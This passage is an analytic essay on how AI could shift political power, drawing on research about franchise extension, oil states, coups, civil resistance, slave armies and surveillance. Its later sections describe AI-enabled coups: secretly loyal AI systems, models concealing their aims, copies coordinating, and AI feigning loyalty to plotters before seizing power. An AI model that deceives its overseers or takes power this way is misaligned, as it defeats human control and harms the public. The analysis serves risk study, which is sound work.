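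This explains why an elite might hand over money but not why it would hand over power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that an elite threatened with revolt struggles to make a believable promise of money. The threat usually passes, as crowds go home and harvests recover, and the elite can then stop paying. Extending the vote lets the majority set taxes in quiet years too. Oddly, this implies that a working class that is always dangerous is less likely to win the vote, because the elite has to keep paying it anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

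Britain's history broadly fits the theory. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Economists measure income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. In England and Wales, the coefficient rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Growth in the number of skilled workers also helped to reduce inequality, so extending the vote doesn't explain the whole fall.

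These reforms may also have happened because the elite's values changed, because rival factions within it wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that each probably played a part. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the role of fear by checking whether European countries extended the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. They found strong support for the theory. But a revolution in a neighbouring country can spread ideas as well as fear, so the test does not completely rule out a change in values.

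Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that the condition θ > μ describes when a revolution would benefit the majority as a group, but individuals decide whether to risk their lives. Anyone who stays at home enjoys the results of a successful revolution without the danger, so a revolt may never start even if the majority would gain from it. Successful revolutionaries have often dealt with this problem by rewarding participants. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Viet Minh, the Communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though its leaders favoured collective farming. Apolte's objection is a strong reason not to predict revolts from inequality alone. It also means a government can protect itself by making participation riskier, without reducing inequality.

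AI would probably affect every term in this model. If income shifted from wages to the owners of AI, the elite's share could rise from 60% to, say, 95%. The majority would then have more to gain from revolt, so the elite would have to concede more to prevent one. In the example, it would have to give up 650 of its 950 to prevent a revolt that destroyed 30% of income. It would therefore prefer repression if that cost less than about 68% of its income, compared with 50% before.

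Repression would probably also become cheaper. A government that shoots strikers or locks down a city loses output because the victims are its workforce, but automated factories would keep running. Cheap repression was already the elite's best option in some very unequal countries. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy is most likely to emerge at middling levels of inequality. Few people want to revolt where inequality is low, as in Singapore. Where it is very high, as in El Salvador or South Africa under apartheid, the elite would rather use force than share power. They cite two statistical studies that tentatively support this pattern.

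It is harder to predict how automation would affect the amount a revolt destroys. Rebels who captured working data centres and robot factories might preserve most of the country's income, since there would be no skilled workers to flee. Or they might find the systems useless without the owners' access codes or replacement chips from abroad. The model assumes, however, that every revolt succeeds. If automated weapons could defeat any crowd, the majority's potential gains from revolt would give it no leverage.

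### Evidence from oil states

Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work, are the nearest existing parallel to a state funded by AI. Michael Ross and other political scientists have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy support.

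Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this. They argued that earlier studies had missed other differences between countries and might have confused cause and effect. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil held back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that oil began to hold back democracy only around 1980. Much of the earlier data could not have shown an effect, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918. A few international companies also took most of the profits from oil outside the West until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic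 at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for a significant producer from $100 to $500 per person, the difference was fivefold.

Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil democratized much more over the same years, which is the relevant comparison. Andersen and Ross's reading explains more of the evidence, although it relies on only about 25 years of data, a period that includes the end of the Cold War.

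Oil seems to have strengthened rulers only after their governments, rather than foreign companies, began to collect the money. A government would likewise have to tax AI companies heavily or take them over before AI income could support it. A country that rented its AI from abroad might see most of the profits go to foreign companies, as oil-producing countries once did.

These studies are about whether oil keeps dictatorships in place, not whether it destroys democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades when it found oil. Its state investment fund now holds over $1.7 trillion,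 or more than $300,000 per person.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small entourage kept the oil money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences largely to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of concessions.

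Oil is an imperfect test for AI, because it gives a government outside income without making its people less able to work. Norwegians kept earning wages and paying taxes, and oil supplies only about 30% of their government's revenue. In the stationary bandit model, outside income has no effect on public spending, while a fall in people's productivity reduces it sharply. Oil states therefore cannot show how a government would behave if most of its people had nothing to sell.

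### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power. They predict an "intelligence curse" once AI does people's work more cheaply. Schools and training would no longer pay for themselves, governments would come to depend on taxing AI companies instead, and people without incomes would lose the means to make demands. Drago and Laine also expect surveillance and autonomous drones to remove the threat of revolt.

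They think this curse would be worse than the one in oil states. An oil ruler still needs some people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and he has a reason to develop the rest of the economy before the oil runs out. AI could take over those jobs, and unlike oil, it would not run out. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 it was 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A rise towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil would be a warning sign that the curse has begun.

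The comparison with oil states leads Drago and Laine to put too much weight on where a ruler's money comes from. A greedy ruler with AI revenue would still want to tax his people if their work produced a surplus. Drago and Laine's argument is much stronger when it relies on people's work losing its value, but that is a prediction about technology that evidence from oil states cannot confirm.

The fiscal part of the prediction follows from simple arithmetic. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can raise by taxing labour:

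(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

In this formula, α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, and less than 10% when capital receives 90%. In the second case, a modern state would have to raise most of its revenue elsewhere.

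Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a broader process called gradual disempowerment. As Irwin and colleagues summarise it, AI outcompetes people in nearly all economic and social roles, and governments respond less and less to citizens because they no longer need citizens' support. This requires no plot or sudden seizure of power. Irwin and colleagues also compare the process to life in rentier states, but they overstate the parallel when they write that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which Oman's health record alone makes hard to believe.

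Gradual disempowerment could also reach the elite. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to keep directing the machines, at least for a while. But if people lose influence because they no longer do the work, a president who leaves every decision to AI advisers could lose it too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists the gradual transfer of control to AI systems among the ways humanity as a whole might permanently lose power.

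### Work, generosity and the vote

The simplest reply to these predictions is that human work may keep its value. Amadori and colleagues describe a broad group of experts who expect AI to replace many workers without ending the economy as we know it. Some expect only partial automation, and even those who expect nearly complete automation think people will still take part as owners and consumers. If AI mostly made people more productive, the stationary bandit model would predict the opposite of a curse. In that model, a ruler whose people became twice as productive would spend four times as much on public goods.

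Drago and Laine answer one version of this reply, that parents will always want human teachers. They accept this, but doubt that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the schools. Their answer works only if parents can't pay either. People who own shares or land, or who do jobs that machines still can't, could hire one another and pay taxes. The intelligence curse therefore requires most people to lose both their wages and any significant ownership of capital.

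Past automation offers limited reassurance. During Engels' Pause, from about 1790 to 1830, British wages stagnated while output per worker grew rapidly. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the new factories. Employers needed large numbers of people even during the pause, but an economy of AI workers would change that.

A more hopeful reply is that AI could make it very cheap for rulers to support their people. Suppose a country produces 100 today, of which its people consume 60, and AI raises output to 3,000. Maintaining everyone's current standard of living would then cost 2% of output. Even a selfish elite might spend that much to avoid trouble or gain a good reputation.

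Rulers could more easily be generous in a very rich economy, but people who depended on that generosity would have no means of insisting that it continue. Wealth also does not guarantee generosity. Equatorial Guinea's government did not provide basic health care for its small population, even though doing so would have taken a modest part of its oil income. Olson notes that a ruler's wants go beyond what he can personally consume, because he can always spend more on military power, prestige and conquest. Governments competing for an AI lead might also see every payment to citizens as money they could have spent on computing power.

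Voters do not have to rely on a ruler's goodwill. A pensioner's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. If a country remained democratic, its citizens could vote to tax AI companies or to own part of them. Olson's reasoning suggests they would tax heavily. Wage earners hold taxes down partly to protect their own earnings. People who lived entirely on public payments would, like the stationary bandit, choose whatever rate raised the most revenue, although they would share the proceeds among millions.

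This is the strongest of the replies, and Drago and Laine partly accept it, since they regard democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse. But Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites granted the vote because they feared revolt, and AI could remove that fear. In 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that an elite could not take the vote back. In their 2006 book they dropped this assumption and concluded that greater inequality makes democracies more vulnerable to coups. An elite that received nearly all of a country's income would have a strong motive to attempt one. Its chances would depend on whether it still needed soldiers and officials and, if so, whether they went along with it.

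## Soldiers and officials who can refuse orders

On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders refused to fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But ministry officials ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not pay him, and a general strike cut off power and transport, so he gave up after four days.

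Rulers have needed the consent of the people who use force for them, because no ruler can hold down a country alone. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to win over his own guards as men with opinions. Guards obey because they want their pay, believe in the ruler's right to command, or fear punishment. But punishing them takes other people who are willing to do it, so a ruler whose guards all stop obeying at once can't force them to start again. AI-controlled weapons might, for the first time, let a ruler use force without that consent.

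### Why officers join or resist a coup

Guards rarely all stop obeying at once, because each has to guess what the others will do. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this problem, drawing on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

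Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at 2 (a promotion) and joining a failed one at −10 (a firing squad). Staying loyal is worth −3 if the coup succeeds, because he loses his job, and 0 if it fails. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he joins when:

2p − 10(1 − p) > −3p, which means p > 2/3

With these values, an officer who loathes the president stays in barracks if he thinks the coup has a 50% chance of success, and one who rather likes the president joins the coup if he thinks the chance is 90%. Success depends on how many other officers join, so an officer's estimate of p depends mostly on what he thinks the others estimate.

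Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Seizing the radio station helps because every officer hears the announcement and knows that the others have heard it too. Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often. Generals can make a coup look like an accomplished fact by calling commanders to a meeting or sending orders down the usual chain.

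Even the most senior officials cannot always count on soldiers to obey them. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in Moscow. But they looked nervous on television and left Boris Yeltsin free to rally opponents at the Russian parliament. Units that were supposed to storm the building held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

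Machines that obeyed one person would not need to guess who was going to win. If a plotter visibly controlled a reliable force of them around the capital, human commanders elsewhere would find his claim to have won much easier to believe and might fall in line without a fight. On Singh's account, then, an automated force could decide the outcome of a coup even if it were only a small part of the army.

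### When unarmed crowds face soldiers

Civilians have also brought down governments by persuading soldiers and officials to stop cooperating. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The paper counted a campaign as successful if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated goal within two years of ending. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

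They attribute the difference partly to the choices of the people sent to stop the protests. Shooting unarmed demonstrators tends to shock bystanders and divide the government's own supporters. Soldiers who face armed rebels are more likely to stay united, because surrendering to people who have been killing their comrades is dangerous.

The data only partly support this explanation. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were about 46 times as high when defections occurred. Leaving aside partial successes, odds that much higher would turn a one-in-three chance of success into a 96% chance. The estimate is based on only 94 campaigns, and it includes defections up to the end of a campaign, when some soldiers may have switched sides because the government was already falling.

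Nonviolent methods also had no statistically significant effect on whether such defections happened, and only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved large-scale defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the other campaigns, officials and other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A government that automated its army but kept human civil servants would still be vulnerable to that kind of withdrawal.

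Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. After separating them, they found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns made them more likely to desert or change sides. Shirking is hard for a ruler to prevent because a soldier who aims high or arrives late can always offer an excuse, but an obedient machine would not shirk.

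Soldiers have also been less open to persuasion when they had little in common with the crowd. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975. By 1980, its forces had destroyed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of East Timor's population had died. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, East Timor's capital. East Timorese activists then took their campaign to Indonesia, where they studied at the universities, used the courts and worked with the Indonesian opposition. A largely nonviolent movement brought down Indonesia's President Suharto in 1998. His successor, under heavy foreign pressure, allowed a referendum in which almost 80% of voters chose independence.

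Autonomous weapons would have even less in common with a crowd than those troops did. East Timor shows that people can sometimes get around an unsympathetic army by winning over the society behind it. This works only if the ruler still depends on that society or on foreign governments.

Researchers now dispute how strong the case for nonviolence is. Dworschak's *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023) reproduced the central results of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book on this research, but explained how researchers might have overlooked some campaigns. Failed nonviolent movements are the most likely to be missing, because governments can crush them before anyone outside notices. Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) reports that the book misstated some results and that others change with modest changes to the statistical model. It concludes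 that the data provide no clear basis for thinking that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum with corrected tables in April 2026. In August they published a working paper whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

That dispute is mainly about whether nonviolence works better than violence. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that governments are in danger when the people who enforce their orders stop enforcing them, and neither side denies this.

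Both nonviolent and violent movements have succeeded much less often in recent years. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) reports that nonviolent revolutions succeeded as much as 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010, when violent ones succeeded 8% of the time. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

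Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign's peak turnout fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely more on demonstrations than on strikes, which disrupt a government more. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have broad support. They did this with human soldiers and police, so the threat that they would refuse orders was already a weaker check than twentieth-century successes suggest.

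### What mass armies won for ordinary people

Soldiers can also gain influence without refusing orders, because a government needs so many of them. Before railways, armies fed themselves largely by foraging, so an army of millions would have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured the size of the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and could eventually take a tenth of a country's population. They shrank after about 1970, as missiles and precise guidance made large numbers of soldiers less useful. The evidence is stronger for the effect of railways than for the effect of missiles.

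To see whether conscripts got anything in return, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, examined countries where some men still lacked the vote. These countries extended it to poorer men 47 times in 1,371 country-years. After adjusting for income, urbanisation and other differences, Ingesson and colleagues estimated the chance of an extension in any one year:

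| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the combination of conscription and war made a clear difference. In 1917, while struggling to win support for conscription, Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses. Britain dropped its property requirement for male voters in 1918, near the end of its first war with compulsory service.

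Governments might have made these concessions because they feared armed men coming home angry, or because they needed to make a dangerous duty seem fair. Ingesson and colleagues favour the second explanation. If fear had been the main cause, conscription should have led to wider democratic reforms just after wars, but they found no such effect. In a related theory, set out in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008), conscripts fight hard only if they have something to gain. Fear of revolution may still have played a role. Aidt and Jensen's work supports the theory that elites extended the vote out of fear, though they also found some evidence that war prompted reform.

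Mass war also seems to have raised taxes on the rich. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage studied inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000 and found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation led to heavy taxes on inherited wealth, but little evidence that wider voting rights did. They argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that people demanded a contribution from the wealthy when the state was conscripting everyone else. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that this happened only where elites lacked the economic resources to block it. An elite that owned most of the economy's AI would have those resources.

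Conscripts have been much less useful in preventing coups. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer them. Argentina had conscription during its coups of 1930, 1955 and 1976, and Chilean conscripts took part in the coup of 1973. French conscripts helped defeat a revolt against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s by disobeying their superiors, but Ingesson and colleagues regard this as an exception. Ordinary soldiers in a well-run army find it hard to organise a refusal. Anyone who compares AI forces with human ones should therefore not assume that the humans would have refused.

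Mass armies can end without people losing the vote. Americans kept their political rights after the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, but they still had leverage as workers and taxpayers. Automation could take away both of those sources of influence at the same time.

### Slave soldiers and the rulers they made

Some rulers tried to avoid depending on their own people by importing an army. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought young men from outside the Islamic world, many of them Turks from the Central Asian steppe, and trained them as soldiers. These mamluks had no local relatives or estates and owed their position entirely to the ruler who bought them. They are the closest historical precedent for a force without ties to the population.

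*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long rulers stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later reigned longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney link this to how each recruited soldiers. European kings could not afford to hire outsiders and depended on landowning nobles, who used their military strength to extract limits on royal power. Nobles with secure rights had less reason to overthrow the king. Sultans with mamluk armies had less need to bargain with local notables, so they never built the same support.

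The two regions differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that slave soldiers shortened reigns. But the history of particular armies shows how they could do so. The caliph al-Mu'tasim built up a Turkish guard in the 830s. In 861 members of the guard murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs reigned over the next nine years, and at least three of them died violently. In Egypt, mamluks killed the sultan in 1250, took power and ruled until the Ottomans conquered the country in 1517.

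The Ottomans also tried to recruit soldiers without local ties. Their officials took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, and trained some of them as janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry. In 1622 the janissaries rebelled against Osman II, who was rumoured to be planning their replacement, and he was dead within days. In 1807 they helped to depose Selim III, who had created a rival army on European lines. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, using artillery troops who stayed loyal to him. By then many janissaries had formed local ties through families and trades in Istanbul.

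Slave soldiers became kingmakers because they controlled the force nearest the ruler and shared interests that differed from his. They wanted pay, status and something to leave to their children. Blaydes describes a tension in Mamluk Egypt between a ruling group that held land in common and members who wanted their own property. The state's income from land fell, which left the state open to invasion.

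AI systems would have no families to provide for, and their developers could train them to obey instead of buying their loyalty. But AI systems could still disobey. One might acquire aims that its developers did not intend and hide them, and thousands of copies of one model could act together without the secret meetings that human conspirators need.

The other route is through the engineers who train an AI system, update it and control access to it. A ruler who could not check the system himself would depend on them. They would have the same ordinary ambitions as a mamluk commander, and they could replace soldiers as the people who decide who rules. The more reliably the system obeyed, the more they would gain by deciding whom it obeyed.

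### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed argument that one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. It concerns systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion, weapons research and cyberattack. If such systems were as efficient as the human brain, companies might run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors.

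An army or ministry could replace staff with AI systems that are openly trained to obey its leader. This need not look like a plot, because a president is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can give respectable reasons for wanting weapons that obey him. Designers might require the system to follow both the law and the president without settling which to obey when they conflict. A war or other emergency would make it easier to rush such a system into service. Afterwards, the new ruler would owe nothing to the allies who had helped him, because he could replace them too.

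Another danger is secret loyalty, where an AI system is built to appear to work for its institution while secretly serving a particular person or group. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is most likely to attempt this, though an official or a foreign state might also try. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, but in 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. Creating it also took enough technical work that someone would probably notice. The danger would grow if AI took over AI research, because fewer people would see what went into each new model, and one generation of models with a secret loyalty could pass it to the next.

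The last factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A small group might use them for planning, propaganda or cyber operations even if the government had automated nothing. Companies may never release the most dangerous abilities, and a short delay in releasing the rest would matter more if research sped up.

These factors can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI would find it easier to hide a secret loyalty from weaker auditors, and could tell openly obedient research systems to build that loyalty. Forethought argues that both democracies and autocracies face this risk. Established democracies have rarely had coups, because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Singh's terms, every officer puts p close to zero. Automation could let a plotter act without changing anyone's mind.

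### What could still stop the plotters

The simplest objection is that human staff will be around for years. As of late 2026, no army has replaced its soldiers with machines. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, and some can steer themselves onto a target after losing contact with their pilot, but people still build, launch and repair them and choose most of the targets. Forethought notes that existing military AI follows instructions and its operators make the legal judgments. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to less than $1, though robots still need major technical advances to match people at every task.

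This is a good reason to doubt that a robot army will carry out a coup soon. It is less reassuring over a decade or two, because plotters do not need to automate everything. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. But those coups worked by persuading human officers that the outcome was already decided. Officers who believed that a machine force could be switched off, or would soon run out of ammunition and spare parts, might decide to wait or fight. Partial automation therefore makes a coup easier but still risky for the plotters. Kapp's experience also suggests that plotters who hold the capital can still fail if they need human officials to pay the bills.

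Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same AI capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, since others could use AI to detect and resist it. A takeover through exclusive access to AI therefore depends on a large, lasting lead over other developers, which Goldstein and Salib consider unlikely. A takeover using military AI that is openly loyal to a president doesn't require such a lead, because a government could buy ordinary systems from several competing companies and still end up with weapons that all obeyed him.

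Cheap drones might shift power towards the weak, although governments can buy far more of them and can control the supply of parts. George Orwell suggested in 1945 that expensive weapons favour despots and that cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance. In Ukraine, small drones have destroyed tanks that cost thousands of times as much, and rebels with similar weapons could inflict heavy losses on an army occupying a city. But drones don't restore the older advantage of unarmed crowds, which was that soldiers might hesitate to shoot them.

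Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. They cannot safely rehearse a coup, and a system that obeys in tests might refuse the real order, perhaps because its developers trained it to. Forethought acknowledges that a coup could succeed with AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that the AI could later take power from the plotters.

The protection this doubt offers depends on how refusals are distributed. If 1,000 human officers each have an independent 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, about 100 will almost certainly refuse. If 1,000 machines run on one AI model with a 10% chance of refusing, they all refuse one time in ten and all obey the rest of the time. When refusal by 5% of the force is enough to stop a coup, the human army nearly always stops it, while the machines stop it one time in ten. When 30% must refuse, the human army almost never stops it, but the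 machines still do one time in ten.

Officers watch one another, so one refusal can prompt others, but a plotter has to guess when that will happen. If the military's systems all ran on a single AI model, someone might be able to find out in advance whether they would obey. Doubt would hold back a cautious plotter, and Forethought warns that a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support him.

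## What rulers know: surveillance, fear and false reports

A leader who asks an AI system whether the army would support him faces an old problem: the people who know the answer have reasons to lie. The Roman emperor Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The economist Wintrobe (1998) uses this story in *The Dictator's Dilemma* to show that even a ruler with enormous power can't know whether people admire him or only pretend to.

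Nicolae Ceaușescu made a more serious mistake in late 1989, when the Romanian leader spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. He expected cheers from the crowd, which Communist Party officials had assembled. It jeered, and he was visibly shocked. He and his wife were executed four days later.

### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe argued that rulers face a "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues accept that repression hides discontent but question whether it makes rulers less secure. A repressive state already has police and informers on its payroll, so it can crack down more cheaply.

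In their model, the ruler and the opposition both see whether the public appears to support him. A popular ruler always receives praise. An unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that he was popular to begin with, the chance that a ruler who hears praise is really popular is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which costs him something but guarantees his survival. If he does not, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular. Suppose that p is 40%, that power is worth 1 to whoever holds it, and that a challenge costs the opposition 0.3. The opposition will then challenge an unprotected ruler if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 30%. These invented numbers give three different outcomes for a ruler who hears praise:

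| Repression | Chance an unpopular ruler hears praise (q) | Chance the praised ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 77% | 0.8 | The opposition stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 0.6 | He gambles and has a 43% chance of falling |
| Heavy | 90% | 43% | 0.2 | He mobilises and survives |

Only the moderately repressive ruler is in danger. For him, mobilising is worse than running the risk, so he holds off and hopes that the praise is sincere. The heavily repressive ruler knows even less about his popularity, but he can crack down so easily that he does it every time. Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds at moderate levels of repression but not at the highest.

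AI could help the moderately repressive ruler by reducing the resources needed to mobilise force, since he could then mobilise without knowing whether he needed to. Surveillance that privately revealed whether he was popular would help him more, because he would mobilise only when he was unpopular. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a managed election can also help. If he rigs the vote so that he always wins when popular and wins 57% of the time when unpopular, a victory is just convincing enough to keep the opposition at home. His chance of survival then rises from 57% to 82%.

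### How hidden discontent becomes a revolt

A ruler's opponents can be as badly informed as he is. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and sixteen months later he went into exile. Even Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the protests. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia, but the tsar fell within weeks.

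Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributes such surprises to preference falsification, in which people publicly express political preferences that differ from their private ones. In his model, people choose a public position by weighing its rewards and punishments against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore the benefits of a new government because one person's choice barely affects whether it comes to power. Siding with the opposition becomes more rewarding as the opposition grows, so a person who stays silent today may speak out once enough others have.

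Suppose ten people all secretly oppose a government, and each will protest only after seeing a certain number of others protest. Their thresholds are:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person protests alone. Nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters. Then the police beat up the brother of a woman whose threshold was two, and she becomes willing to join just one protester. When she does, there are two, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of two. That makes three, and the cascade continues until all ten are on the street.

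The day before, public behaviour would have shown only one opponent among the ten people. A secret ballot would have revealed that all ten were opposed, but not that one woman's anger would be enough to start a revolt. To predict a cascade, a ruler has to know how many others must act before each person will join them.

He can stop one with less information. If the police detain the woman before she goes out, the protest ends with one person. If they miss her and detain the person whose threshold is six, six people are already protesting. In a real city many people have similar thresholds, so removing one person from a large crowd rarely leaves a gap that stops others from joining. Early detection is therefore much more useful to a government than late detection. An early arrest can still backfire if news of it angers others enough to lower their thresholds.

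Kuran thinks the memory of a cascade also helps explain why revolutionary governments turn on people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders have just seen how quickly a regime's support can vanish, and fear that any opposition they tolerate could become unstoppable.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI helps a government prevent unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition systems. When a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had roughly 18 more incidents (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts for facial-recognition AI (about 0.2 standard deviations) in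 the next quarter. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

The estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, when it was based only on the variation in unrest predicted by local weather and by whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China. This makes it less likely that another local change, such as economic growth, caused both the unrest and the purchases. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, so software was already replacing, on a small scale, some of the people who might refuse an order.

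Measuring the effect on later protests is harder, because troubled areas buy more AI and a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. Where the stock of security AI was one standard deviation larger, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by more than half, but cameras alone did not reduce it.

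The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost nothing to about half. But AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference to unrest, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from better local government in general. Censorship could distort the news reports, although Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. The researchers do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

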